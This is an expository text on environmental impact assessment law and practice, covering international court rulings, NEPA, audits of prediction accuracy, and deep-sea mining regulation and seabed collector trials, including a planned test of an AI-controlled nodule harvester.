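In 2010 the International Court of Justice decided *Pulp Mills*, a case Argentina had brought against Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river along their border. The court held that general international law now requires a state to assess the environmental impact of a planned industrial activity that risks significant harm to another state, particularly to a shared resource. The state must carry out the assessment before the project starts and monitor the effects for as long as the project runs.

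But the court let each state determine in its own law what an assessment must cover, so an assessment can be thin. It also found that the legal instruments Argentina relied on created no duty to consult the people affected. Uruguay had broken its obligation to inform Argentina and negotiate with it before authorising the mill. Argentina had not proved that the mill was causing unlawful pollution, so the court declared the breach and let the mill keep operating. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had built a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border without the required assessment, and again ordered no remedy beyond declaring the breach.

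The US National Environmental Policy Act is also procedural. An agency must study significant effects and feasible alternatives, but it may then approve the most harmful option if another law allows it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the statute "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in the Supreme Court's 2025 opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reprints.

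The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had prepared an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). A lower court still found it inadequate, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling the railway might encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere.

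The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by 8 votes to 0. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), it held that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that judges owe agencies substantial deference on such questions. Three justices reached the same result on a narrower ground. They reasoned that the board could not have rejected the railway because of harm done by the oil industry, so it had no reason to study that harm.

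Under the ruling, an assessment can extend beyond the construction site. Polluted run-off from the railway counts even if it harms fish many miles downstream, because the railway causes it. New oil wells at the start of the line may not count, although the line would carry their oil. The court also recognised that a project's approval can remain in force while the agency corrects a flawed statement, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes. Construction can therefore go ahead even if a challenger proves that the statement is flawed.

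### How often the predictions came true

Few researchers have checked forecasts against finished projects. A review of 181 Australian environmental impact statements, published by R.C. Buckley in 1991, found their predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. An American audit in the 1980s checked 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague.

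The most informative figures come from Britain, because the auditors counted the predictions they could not test. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check only 488 of them, or 56%, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. They could not check the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effects depended on time. Of all 865 predictions, 44% proved accurate or nearly accurate, 12% proved inaccurate and the rest could not be checked, so the true share of accurate or nearly accurate predictions could be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

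These rates are not directly comparable, since the auditors chose different projects and different definitions of accuracy. Their results agree better in showing that assessments rarely miss a type of impact altogether, but often get the size of an impact wrong, in either direction, or describe it too loosely to test. The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports the same pattern and adds that assessors tend not to state how uncertain their predictions are, partly because they want to look confident and avoid challenge.

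The prediction "the catch in a standard net survey will fall by no more than 10% within two years" can be proved false if someone carries out the survey before and after construction, whereas "fish numbers may decline slightly" is too vague to be easily proved false. Good testable predictions need comparable cases. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) gives the example of a proposed marina, for which biologists compared the organisms at existing marinas with those at natural sites in the area. The assessors for Lake Ellsworth had no comparable case because no earlier expedition had sampled a lake like it.

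An environmental impact assessment can be useful even when its predictions are inaccurate. In six projects in Western Australia, managers responded to many impacts whether or not the assessment had predicted them accurately, and some of their actions prevented harm. In these projects, identifying the right problem may have mattered more than estimating its size. Relying on later correction works only where people remain on site or can return.

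### When the developer writes the assessment

In most countries the developer pays for the assessment and either writes it or hires consultants to write it. A consultant who predicts serious harm may lose the next contract, and a developer has little reason to make a prediction that could later be proved wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) requires private American operators in Antarctica, including tourism companies, to assess their own activities. At Lake Ellsworth, the scientists who wanted to drill wrote the evaluation. The British government funded them through a research council and also decided whether to give them a permit.

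The audits give only limited evidence of bias, since an inaccurate prediction can overstate harm as well as understate it. In at least one case, forecasts of benefits were more clearly skewed. Three coal mines in caribou habitat in British Columbia created only 59% of the jobs and 34% of the tax revenue that their developers had forecast. An authority that weighed the forecast benefits against the damage to the habitat used figures that were far too favourable to the mines.

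It makes sense to involve the developer, who knows the project best and can change the design while changes are still easy to make. The Lake Ellsworth engineers made much of their probe from titanium because it is easy to clean, and they avoided recesses where microbes could hide. An outsider assessing the finished probe could have criticised its materials or shape but would have found them much harder to change. The usual remedies therefore let the developer write the assessment and have other people check it.

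One check is independent review by a body such as the Netherlands' NCEA, a commission of experts that examines assessments and advises governments at home and abroad. After it reviewed the assessment for AMAN, a very large green hydrogen project in Mauritania, two ministries proposed assessing the country's whole hydrogen sector, according to the NCEA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). A sector-wide assessment could address cumulative effects that an assessment of one project would miss. This example comes from the commission's own account of its work, and a government can ignore its advice. Governments in countries such as Guinea and Indonesia now also involve the NCEA at the start of planning, when there are still alternatives to choose between (NCEA, 2026).

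Public comment can expose facts that a developer missed or left out, especially when local residents know the area. The deep seabed and the lakes under Antarctica have no residents, so comments have to come from other governments, scientists and campaign groups, who usually depend on the developer's data. At Lake Ellsworth, an international advisory committee of independent scientists reviewed the draft assessment, but none of its members had local experience to compare with the draft's predictions.

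The third check is required follow-up, which would penalise vague or optimistic forecasts if authorities enforced it. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) found that monitoring and auditing are among the weakest parts of assessment worldwide. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in England, Glasson and others have compared actual effects with the predictions sector by sector. Glasson lists a lack of good monitoring data among the problems. The biodiversity agreement requires the state that controls an activity to monitor it. If an assessment under another treaty included no monitoring, that state has to carry it out and publish the results, according to Harvard University's *Environmental Impact Assessment*.

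Bond (2024) would shift money from prediction to follow-up. He proposes charging developers, including those whose projects need no assessment, to pay for monitoring projects and adjusting them as their effects become clear. Assessments would become much shorter. This approach would suit a wind farm, whose operator can slow the turbines when birds start to die. It would protect a lake under the ice much less, because nobody can remove microbes that have begun to multiply there.

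## Deep-sea mining permits and harm thresholds

An environmental impact assessment predicts how much harm a project will do, but a regulator must decide how much harm to allow. The International Seabed Authority has not yet decided this for mining on the international seabed. Companies want to collect polymetallic nodules, lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie on the mud, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. A collector vehicle working more than four kilometres down would pick up the nodules along with the top few centimetres of sediment, leaving a plume of mud that would drift and then settle on nearby animals. The ship above would create a second plume when it discharged the water pumped up with the nodules. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the Authority has no working mine to learn from.

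### Sponsors, contracts and reports

A company needs a sponsoring state, which must belong to the Authority and is responsible for making the company follow the rules. The company then submits a plan of work, which describes what it intends to do and where. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the Council of 36 states, which decides. If the Council approves the plan, the company signs a 15-year exploration contract, which the Council can extend. The contract lets the company survey, take samples and test equipment, but not mine for profit.

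An applicant for nodule rights usually has to propose enough seabed for two mines. The Authority keeps half as a reserved area for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own future mining company.

Every contractor sends the Commission an annual report. In July 2026 the Commission's chair told the Council that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily but many had spent much less than projected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The contractors blamed the lack of rules for commercial mining. The slowdown affects future limits as well as future mines, because contractors are supposed to collect the baseline data for those limits during exploration.

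To mine commercially, a company would need a second plan of work under exploitation regulations that the Council is still negotiating. At the July session, delegations worked from the third revision of a consolidated draft, which includes two rounds of trials. Test mining would take place at a reduced scale during exploration and supply field data for the environmental impact assessment. Pilot mining would follow the award of a mining contract and test the full system before commercial production. One delegation thought two rounds too expensive, and many would exempt equipment already proven elsewhere. Others replied that the same machine can have very different effects at different sites. Delegations also disagreed about whether the Council should have to approve the move from pilot mining to production.

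### Regional plans and closed areas

A contract covers one site, but several mines can affect the same region. The Authority therefore writes regional environmental management plans, which set aside areas where nobody may mine. The plan for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, adopted in 2012, originally protected nine squares, each 400 kilometres on a side. A 100-kilometre buffer along each edge is meant to keep plumes away from the core. The Authority added four more areas in 2021.

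An auditor can check from a ship's track whether a company has mined inside a closed area. Checking whether the closed areas protect the kinds of animals that live at the mine sites is harder. Companies already held contracts for much of the middle of the zone when the Authority drew the closed areas, so most of these areas lie towards the zone's edges, where the seabed and its animals may differ from those at the mine sites.

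In July 2026 delegates agreed that the Council should consider a mining application only if a regional plan covers that area and type of mineral. They disagreed about whether to make applicants wait while a plan is under review or apply the existing plan. One delegation wanted the Authority to consider any application within two years even if no plan was ready. Observers opposed this because a deadline could lead to a hasty plan. The Council also has to decide whether a revised plan should change contracts it has already approved. If those contracts stay the same, a mine could operate for decades under limits that newer evidence has shown to be too lax.

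### Zones around a mining machine

The Law of the Sea Convention requires the International Seabed Authority to guard against "harmful effects". It also requires the Authority to reject an application when substantial evidence indicates a risk of "serious harm", and allows emergency orders to prevent such harm. The Convention sets no numerical threshold for either term. In November 2022 the Authority's Council decided to develop binding thresholds, and a group of experts began work a year later. The resulting draft report, the Authority's *Development of environmental threshold values*, was released for consultation in August 2026 and covers metals, sediment, noise and light.

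The experts start from ecological reference points, which are levels of measurable and meaningful change in living things, such as a certain percentage of a population being affected. These points separate three zones around the source of a disturbance. They used data on deep-sea corals and sponges to show how the method works for suspended sediment.

| Zone | Expected effects | Sediment in the water, in the experts' example |
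|---|---|---|
| High impact | Severe, possibly irreversible damage, mainly on the mined ground and right beside it | Above 53 mg per litre, the level that affects 50% of animals |
| Moderate impact | Clear effects, mostly temporary or not lethal | 6 to 53 mg per litre |
| Influence | Mining is detectable but does little or no harm | Up to 6 mg per litre, the level that affects 5% of animals |

In the example, the outermost zone's boundary of 6 milligrams per litre is at least 200 times the natural sediment level in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which is 0.02 to 0.03 milligrams per litre. Water just inside that boundary would be far muddier than anything the local animals normally meet, yet the experts describe conditions there as typically within the range of natural variability.

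The boundaries are also uncertain. They rest on 54 data points from 16 papers and data sets, mostly on adult animals. In a 2026 review, Wang and others proposed calling anything above 10 milligrams per litre severe, about a fifth of the level in the table. In the experiments, sediment had much stronger effects when it came in pulses than when it came continuously, and a collector that passes back and forth would probably produce pulses. The experts concluded that the data were too sparse to set even interim limits. They had too little information to attempt an example for the plume that the ship discharges in midwater.

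Even well-founded boundaries would not limit the damage by themselves, because they only describe where each degree of harm occurs. A mine's high-impact zone could grow indefinitely without violating them. A regulator also has to set a maximum size for the zone, for example by requiring sediment concentrations to stay below 6 milligrams per litre everywhere more than two kilometres from the collector. An auditor could check that with a sensor at the right distance. How large a zone to accept is a political choice, which the experts left to the Authority's members.

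### Two ways to set a level for metals

Disturbed sediment can release metals into the water. The experts considered two methods of deciding how much metal marks the edge of each zone.

One way to set a harm threshold is to borrow existing water-quality standards, such as those of Australia and New Zealand. To derive a standard, toxicologists expose different species to a metal and find the highest concentration that has no observed effect on each. They fit a curve to the results and read off the concentration that should protect a chosen share of species. The Australian and New Zealand guidelines set that share at 99% for places such as marine parks, 95% for most marine waters and 80% for highly disturbed ones.

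In the experts' example, the 99% level marks the outer limit of the zone of influence, and the 80% level separates that zone from the zone of moderate impact. A regulator can then work out how much clean water must mix with the plume to bring it within a limit. If the plume contains a concentration *C* of a metal, natural seawater contains *B* and the limit is *L*, the water must be diluted by a factor of

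(*C* − *B*) / (*L* − *B*).

The metal that needs the most dilution sets the size of the zone.

The formula does not work if natural seawater already exceeds the limit, because no amount of it can then dilute the plume enough. A draft revision of the guidelines sets the 99% level for copper at 0.12 micrograms per litre, but bottom water in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone naturally contains about 0.29, so the experts had to leave the revised copper figures out of their example. For cobalt, the 99% level is 0.005 micrograms per litre and the 80% level is 150, so the zone of influence would include water whose cobalt content varied by a factor of 30,000. The guidelines are based mainly on tests on coastal species, and nobody knows how well they apply to deep-seabed animals.

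The other method starts from the natural background:

threshold = mean + *n* × standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much natural readings vary around their mean. Suppose a metal's natural level averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 1. If the regulator sets the warning at *n* = 3 standard deviations above the mean and the stop at *n* = 5, the warning comes at 13 units and the stop at 15.

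A sensor with a typical error of 1 can barely distinguish a true level of 13 from a true level of 15. About 95% of its readings will fall between 11 and 15 in the first case and between 13 and 17 in the second, and a reading of 14 fits both equally well.

Sensor error also multiplies false alarms. If natural levels follow a bell curve and the machine takes one independent reading a minute, natural variation alone would cause about two false warnings a day and a false stop every six or seven years, even with a perfect sensor. A sensor error of 1 would raise this to about 24 false warnings a day and a false stop every three or four days. Averaging 16 readings would cut random error to a quarter, but the machine would keep working for those 16 minutes, and averaging would not correct a sensor that always reads too low.

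Real background data cause a similar problem. The next table gives concentrations in micrograms per kilogram of seawater. The guideline figures are in micrograms per litre, which is nearly the same, and come from the draft revision where one exists. The last column comes from four samples taken during a collector trial in 2021.

| Metal | Natural mean | Highest natural reading | Mean + 3 standard deviations | 99% guideline | Highest reading in the plume |
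|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| Zinc | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 3.3 | 1.77 |
| Copper | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The experts used *n* = 3 for the edge of the zone of high impact. That puts the plume's highest nickel reading in the worst zone, while the guideline method puts the same water outside all three zones. A zinc alarm set at 2.11 would have gone off in undisturbed seawater but not in the plume. For nickel, *n* = 2 gives a level of 0.61 and *n* = 3 gives 0.64, so a 5% measurement error would be enough to confuse the two.

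There is no scientific basis yet for choosing *n*. The experts took the values 1, 2 and 3 from limits on cloudy water for a port project at Gladstone, Australia, and stressed that these were only illustrations. A level three standard deviations above the mean is unusual but may be harmless, while months of exposure to a level within the natural range may cause harm.

The International Seabed Authority's experts disagreed about which method to use in the meantime. Several preferred the background method because it uses data from the region where mining would happen. Others preferred the guidelines because they rest on an established way of measuring harm. Some suggested using background levels only to mark the outer edge of a mine's influence and relying on biological evidence for the inner zones. The last suggestion fits the evidence best, because background statistics can show that a plume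 has probably arrived, but its effects on animals can be learned only by observing them.

Either use of background data needs a baseline long enough to include unusual years. At a Korean site in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, about three times as much material sank to the seabed in 2008, a La Niña year, as in an average year of the previous five. A contractor who had measured only those five years would have mistaken the natural change for an effect of mining. In the negotiations over the exploitation rules, some delegates called a proposed minimum of 15 years of monitoring data unfeasible, while others insisted on a record long enough to assess natural variability.

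### Combined stresses

An animal near a collector would experience metals, suspended mud, burial, noise and light together. If each has its own limit, all of them can stay within their limits while their combined effect does serious harm. Suppose three metals are each at 60% of their limits. A regulator who checks them one by one finds no breach. If their effects add up, the regulator should instead require

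*C*₁/*L*₁ + *C*₂/*L*₂ + *C*₃/*L*₃ ≤ 1,

where each *C* is a concentration and each *L* is the limit for that metal. The total here is 1.8, well above what is allowed. Adding can also give the wrong answer, because some stresses strengthen each other and others partly cancel out. Laboratory studies suggest that high pressure, which deep-sea animals always live under, makes mixtures of metals more lethal.

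The experts propose a single set of zones for each mine, with boundaries that follow whichever stress reaches furthest or affects the most sensitive animals. This is stricter than looking at one stress alone, but it doesn't account for the combined effect of several stresses. A place where mud and metals each reach 80% of their limits would lie outside the boundary for both.

Bulk toxicity testing measures the combined effect of the sediment's ingredients more directly, without anyone having to know how their separate effects interact. Technicians mix sediment from the proposed site with seawater, expose animals to the mixture and dilute it until it stops harming them. Chemical analysis then helps identify which ingredient does the most damage. The developers of Solwara 1, a planned mine in Papua New Guinea's national waters, used this kind of test in their environmental impact statement.

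The test is limited because laboratories can't readily reproduce deep-sea pressure and usually have to substitute shallow-water species for the animals at the site. It is also done before mining starts, so it can't serve as an alarm while the collector works. However, a regulator could convert the result into a required dilution and have sensors check that it is met.

Some thresholds would have little evidence behind them. For light, the only figure available to the experts, 0.1 microwatts per square metre, comes from copepods (small crustaceans) living in sunlit water. Animals that have never seen sunlight may well be more sensitive. For noise, the experts could apply existing guidelines on hearing damage in marine mammals, but there are no comparable figures for invertebrates, which would live closest to the collectors.

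### Required results or required steps

The Authority prefers outcome-based rules, which set a binding result and let the contractor decide how to achieve it. Such a rule might cap the sediment level two kilometres from the collector without specifying the machine's speed or design. A prescriptive rule specifies the steps, such as carrying two sediment sensors, monitoring the site for a set number of years or completing a trial before applying. Planetary protection has also moved towards outcome-based rules, from the heat treatment prescribed for Viking to a limit on the probability of contamination that each team has to argue it can meet.

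At the July 2026 session, Eden Charles, the interim head of the Enterprise, argued that the outcome-based approach encourages innovation, lets contractors adopt the best available technology and makes the regulations shorter. Nauru, which sponsors a contractor, also supported the approach. South Africa, speaking for the African Group, replied that the approach should not replace minimum requirements and mandatory procedures where these are needed to protect the environment. The group wanted thresholds tied to specified monitoring and to compulsory responses, including changing or suspending the work.

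Delegates disagreed about which standards should be finished before the first mining application. Germany wanted more of them finished, because applicants need to know what they must comply with. The African Group wanted standards on inspections, reports and remote electronic monitoring to be included. China thought the first batch should cover only what applicants need to prepare their applications. Delegates also disagreed about moving detailed requirements out of the regulations and into separate documents. This affects the requirements' legal force, since the Authority's "standards" will bind contractors but its "guidelines" will only advise them.

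The case for outcome-based rules is strong when regulators can measure the outcome and know what level to require. A rule that prescribed today's collector design could prevent companies from building a cleaner one. The case is weaker for deep-sea mining because the draft threshold report found no agreed level for metals or sediment. If a contract required "no harmful metal levels", the contractor and the Authority would be left to argue about what level was harmful after the mining had taken place. By contrast, an auditor can already check whether a company monitored for ten years or fitted working sensors.

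But a company can follow every prescribed step and still cause serious damage. The African Group's position allows for both kinds of rule. Minimum requirements could apply from the start, and binding limits on harm could follow as evidence improves. This would work only if the contracts allowed the Authority to tighten limits later. Companies will resist such terms because they need predictable rules to raise money. In July, Brazil argued for precaution where the science is too weak to define a threshold, while Charles stressed that the Enterprise needs operational predictability.

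### The American route

The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to issue companies licenses to explore the international seabed and permits to mine it. In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply under this law. Leticia Carvalho, secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

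In August 2026, NOAA published TMC USA's combined application for an exploration licence and a mining permit in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). TMC USA's parent, The Metals Company, expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026), but NOAA had not announced one by 5 December.

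Other companies are also applying. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported in June that Vancouver-based Deep Sea Minerals had received a finding of "substantial compliance" for its exploration application. Deep Sea Minerals (2026) announced on 4 December that NOAA had found the application fully compliant. Such findings are not approvals. US representatives told the Council in July that the notices NOAA had published by then meant only that an application contained the required information, and that a public hearing and 60 days for comment would follow.

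Two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over its certification of an exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, arguing that the public has too little information to comment on. The Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, says in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency released none of the relevant material, including studies of the environmental effects and evidence that the company qualifies for a licence. If that is right, outside scientists can't check the company's predictions or its baseline before NOAA decides.

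The United States is also leasing seabed in its federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction and the 1980 act does not apply. Its first auction, for an area off American Samoa, was scheduled for 19 November 2026. According to The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (2026), a judge threw out the federal fisheries agency's sign-off for the sale shortly beforehand. The government went ahead with the sale. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported that one private company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres (about 127,000 square kilometres), or 19 cents an acre.

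### When two authorities license the same seabed

Applications under the 1980 act compete with the Authority's contracts, but US leases in federal waters do not. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that applications made outside the Convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the Authority's reserved areas. A second licensing body can weaken the Authority's limits even if its own rules are just as strict.

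The Authority's main power over a company is to refuse or withdraw a contract. That threat is much weaker if the company can get permission elsewhere. A company can compare the two sets of rules and choose the one that requires less monitoring or allows a faster decision. US representatives told the Council that their system has strong environmental and transparency standards. Outsiders cannot judge that claim for commercial mining until NOAA publishes the conditions of a permit.

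Separate limits can also add up to more harm than either authority intended. Suppose each authority allows a mine to raise the sediment level at a shared boundary by up to 6 milligrams per litre. If two mines each raise it by 4, both comply, but the animals there experience an increase of 8. An auditor's sensor at the boundary would measure the total but not each mine's contribution. Similarly, if the Authority limits mining to 10% of a region and another government permits mining on a further 5%, 15% of the region could be mined. The two would have to share a single limit, as satellite fleets from different countries would have to share a limit on dead satellites.

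Mining under another licence could also distort the Authority's comparisons. Scientists assess the damage at a mined site by monitoring it alongside a reference area, which is a site left undisturbed. If a plume from a US-licensed mine disturbed the reference area, the damage at the Authority's own site could look smaller than it is.

Competition puts pressure on the Authority to finish its rules quickly. China told the Council that agreement on the exploitation regulations would be the most effective response to unilateral mining. Monaco said the regulations were not ready and needed detailed negotiation. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, urged members to resist pressure to hurry. If the Council adopted the rules before anyone could justify the harm thresholds, the otherwise complete mining code would lack some of its most important numbers.

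The Authority still has some influence over The Metals Company through Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary that holds an exploration contract with the Authority. Greenpeace told the Council that data collected under that contract had supported the US applications. In July the Council extended the contract while an inquiry into the subsidiary's compliance was still under way.

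## Seabed tests of mining machines, including one run by AI

Regulators need evidence of how collector machines affect nearby animals to set a harm threshold for deep-sea mining, but only a few trials have produced any. Scientists have towed a plough and driven prototype collectors across small patches of the Pacific seabed, then gone back to see which animals had returned, in one case 44 years later. A trial planned for 2027 would test a machine that uses AI to decide whether to pick up each nodule.

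### Comparing two places at two times

Counting animals at a test site before and after mining doesn't show how much of the change the machine caused, because deep-sea populations also rise and fall with the supply of food sinking from the surface. Biologists deal with this by using a before-after-control-impact design. They sample the test site and an undisturbed reference area before the machine starts, and sample both again afterwards. The change at the reference area is their estimate of what would have happened at the test site anyway. The machine's effect is then

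*E* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*R*₂ − *R*₁),

where *T* is the number of animals per square metre at the test site, *R* is the number at the reference area, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after.

Suppose more food than usual reaches the seabed in the year of a trial.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test site | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Reference area | 200 | 260 | +60 |

A plain before-and-after comparison suggests that the machine killed 5% of the animals. The full design gives an effect of −10 − 60 = −70 animals per square metre. Without the machine, the test site would probably have held 260, so it lost 27% of them. In a bad year, the plain comparison would overstate the damage. If both sites fell from 200 to 140, it would attribute a 30% loss to the machine, even though the machine caused none of it.

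This design makes the result less precise because it combines the sampling errors of four averages. If each average has a typical error of 20, the estimated effect has a typical error of 40, and its 95% range runs from about −148 to +8. The scientists could not then rule out that the machine had no effect. Four times as many samples would halve the error and narrow the range to between −109 and −31.

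The reference area also has to resemble the test site. Suppose the reference area started with 400 animals per square metre and rose by the same 30%, to 520. Subtracting the changes now gives an effect of −130, while comparing the percentages still gives −70. The correct figure depends on whether extra food adds a fixed number of animals or a fixed proportion, which is usually unknown.

### Weak baselines

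Outside scientists have found these weaknesses in real proposals. In 2024 Beijing Pioneer, a Chinese contractor, published an environmental impact statement for a collector test in the western Pacific. Jones, Van Audenhaege and colleagues (2024) reviewed it for the Deep-Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of deep-sea researchers, in *Commentary on “Environmental Impact Statement”*. They found the contractor had collected only 12 small sediment animals from three cores at the test site and 17 from three cores at the reference area. A count of 12 has a typical random error of about 3.5, so mining could kill a third of the animals and the drop would still look like chance.

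Nodules covered 65% of the seabed at the test site but 25% at the reference area, whose sediment had about half as much organic carbon. One table listed a freshwater flea as the second most abundant tiny animal, which suggests contaminated equipment or a misidentification.

The contractor's model predicted that the sediment plume would travel less than 3.5 kilometres. In earlier collector trials, according to Jones and colleagues, plumes travelled more than 4 to 5 kilometres and were still over ten times as dense as the natural background at that distance. The model used a single particle size, although the contractor's own experiment had found a wide range of sizes. A plume that travels further than predicted can spread beyond the monitored area or even disturb the reference area.

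Reviewers had raised a similar complaint about the 2022 trial by Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), The Metals Company's subsidiary. In the public comments collected by NORI (2022), scientists including Ellen Pape of Ghent University objected that NORI's statement "completely lacks biological baseline information on species or genus level". Under the Seabed Authority's guidance, a reference area's species should be comparable with those at the test site, which a list of broad animal groups can't show. NORI revised the statement and the trial went ahead. The DOSI publications list, from the same network of researchers, includes a letter asking the Authority to clarify why it approved the revised version.

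The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) notes that some contractors still do more baseline sampling than others, and recommends that contractors give more thought to measuring variation in space and time.

### What earlier trials found

| Trial | Disturbance | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Collector test, 1979 | A strip about 8 metres wide | 44 years |
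| DISCOL, 1989 | Plough tracks across a circle of 10.8 square kilometres | 26 years |
| Patania II, 2021 | Collector tracks in two contract areas | Research project runs to 2029 |
| NORI-D, 2022 | About 80 kilometres of tracks, or roughly half a square kilometre | Two months, in the results published in 2025 |
| Eureka III, planned for 2027 | Up to 0.011 square kilometres | Three years planned |

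In 2023, a British-led expedition returned to the 1979 site in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (2025), the expedition's paper in Nature, reports that the tracks were still clearly visible and that many groups of animals had not recovered. Others had begun to return, including small sediment animals and some large ones that live fixed in place. The plume had left little detectable trace outside the tracks. These findings depend mainly on comparing the track with undisturbed seabed nearby, which assumes that the two were alike before the machine arrived.

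In DISCOL, a German experiment in the Peru Basin, a ship towed an eight-metre-wide plough-harrow across the site 78 times, burying the nodules instead of removing them. The plough marks were still there after 26 years, and Vonnahme and colleagues (2020) found microbial activity up to four times lower in disturbed sediment. Stratmann and colleagues (2018), whose paper NORI (2022) cites in its impact statement, found that the flow of carbon through the animal food web also remained reduced. A plough is only a rough substitute for a collector, but the experiment is good evidence that disturbed sediment takes decades to recover.

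Patania II was a prototype collector built by the Belgian company GSR. Before its trials, the European research project MiningImpact carried out baseline surveys in 2019 and chose a trial site and a reference site in each of two contract areas, one Belgian and one German, according to JPI Oceans (2023). During the trials in April and May 2021, independent scientists worked from a separate ship, while MIT researchers measured the plume near the collector from GSR's vessel (Ocean Mining Intel's *GSR Releases Publication with BGR and the MiningImpact Consortium of Scientists*). Greenpeace's *The Deep-Sea Contradiction* reports that the prototype came loose at one point and was temporarily lost on the seabed.

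The MIT team found that 92% to 98% of the disturbed sediment stayed within two metres of the bottom. Jones and colleagues describe plumes more than four kilometres away, but the two findings are compatible because a small fraction of a very large mass is enough to cloud such clear water. Companies tend to emphasise how much sediment settles nearby, while critics emphasise how far the rest travels. Which matters more depends on how little sediment can harm the animals, a threshold the Authority's experts could not set.

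The NORI-D trial was much larger. The Metals Company and its contractor Allseas brought up 3,021 wet tons of nodules at a sustained rate of 86.4 tons an hour, according to *Seabed Mining's Low Costs Depend on Unrealistic Fleet Productivity* (Barnard, 2026). The trial also caused an unplanned discharge of water from the ship. The International Seabed Authority's *NORI Investigation report* (2023) reproduces the contractor's account, together with outside reviews.

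Biologists sampled the NORI-D seabed for two years before the trial and again two months after it. Stewart and colleagues published the results in December 2025 as *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity*. They sorted 4,350 animals larger than 0.3 millimetres into 788 species. Inside the machine's tracks, the density of animals fell by 37% and the number of species by 32%. Animal numbers had also changed over time without any mining, so a researcher comparing only samples from before and after the trial could have mistaken that change for an effect of the machine.

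Where only the plume had settled, Stewart and colleagues found no drop in the number of animals, but the balance between species had shifted and diversity was lower. A survey that recorded broad groups instead of species, like the one Pape and others had criticised, would have missed these changes. Two months is too short to show whether the animals come back or to reveal slower losses, such as a failure to breed.

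### An AI-controlled collector

Eureka III, the machine planned for 2027, is meant to avoid most of this damage by neither driving on the sediment nor sucking it up. Impossible Metals, a Californian company, is developing the underwater vehicle, which would be about the size of a 20-foot shipping container. It would control its depth by changing its buoyancy, hover above the seabed, find nodules with cameras and AI, and pick them up one at a time with 16 robotic arms.

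So far the company has tested only smaller versions. In September 2026 one of its robots steered itself to the Pacific seabed more than 4,000 metres down, collected about 450 grams of nodules and came back, as Marine Technology News' *Impossible Metals Tests AI Autonomous Deep Sea Mining Robot* (2026) reports. The test shows that the robot can find and lift nodules at that depth, but it provides little evidence about side effects, which would be hard to detect after removing so little rock.

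The company's partner for the larger test is BGR, Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, which holds an exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority. BGR released a draft *Environmental Impact Statement for small-scale testing of an AI-controlled nodule harvester* (2024) for consultation when the partners still hoped to run the test in early 2026. It filed the current statement on 9 February 2026. According to the Authority's *Review of the environmental impact statement submitted by the Federal Institute* (2026), the plan is to test for four days in the third quarter of 2027 on a strip of 250 by 45 metres (11,250 square metres).

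The monitoring follows the before-after-control-impact design. BGR will survey the trial site and a reference site before the test, track the plume during it, and survey again immediately afterwards and two and three years later. Scientists used the same reference site for Patania II in 2021, so they can measure each machine's effect against the same piece of seabed and then compare the two machines, even though the trials are six years apart. Scientists whom the company consulted in 2024 thought this comparison would be the most valuable result. However, anything unusual at the reference site, such as a mudslide or leftover sediment from the earlier trial, can distort the measured effects of both machines.

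Three years of follow-up should be enough to measure the immediate losses and perhaps the start of a recovery. It can't show whether the site will recover fully, since scientists still saw effects 26 and 44 years after earlier disturbances. The nodules will not return on any human timescale, because they grow only a few millimetres in a million years.

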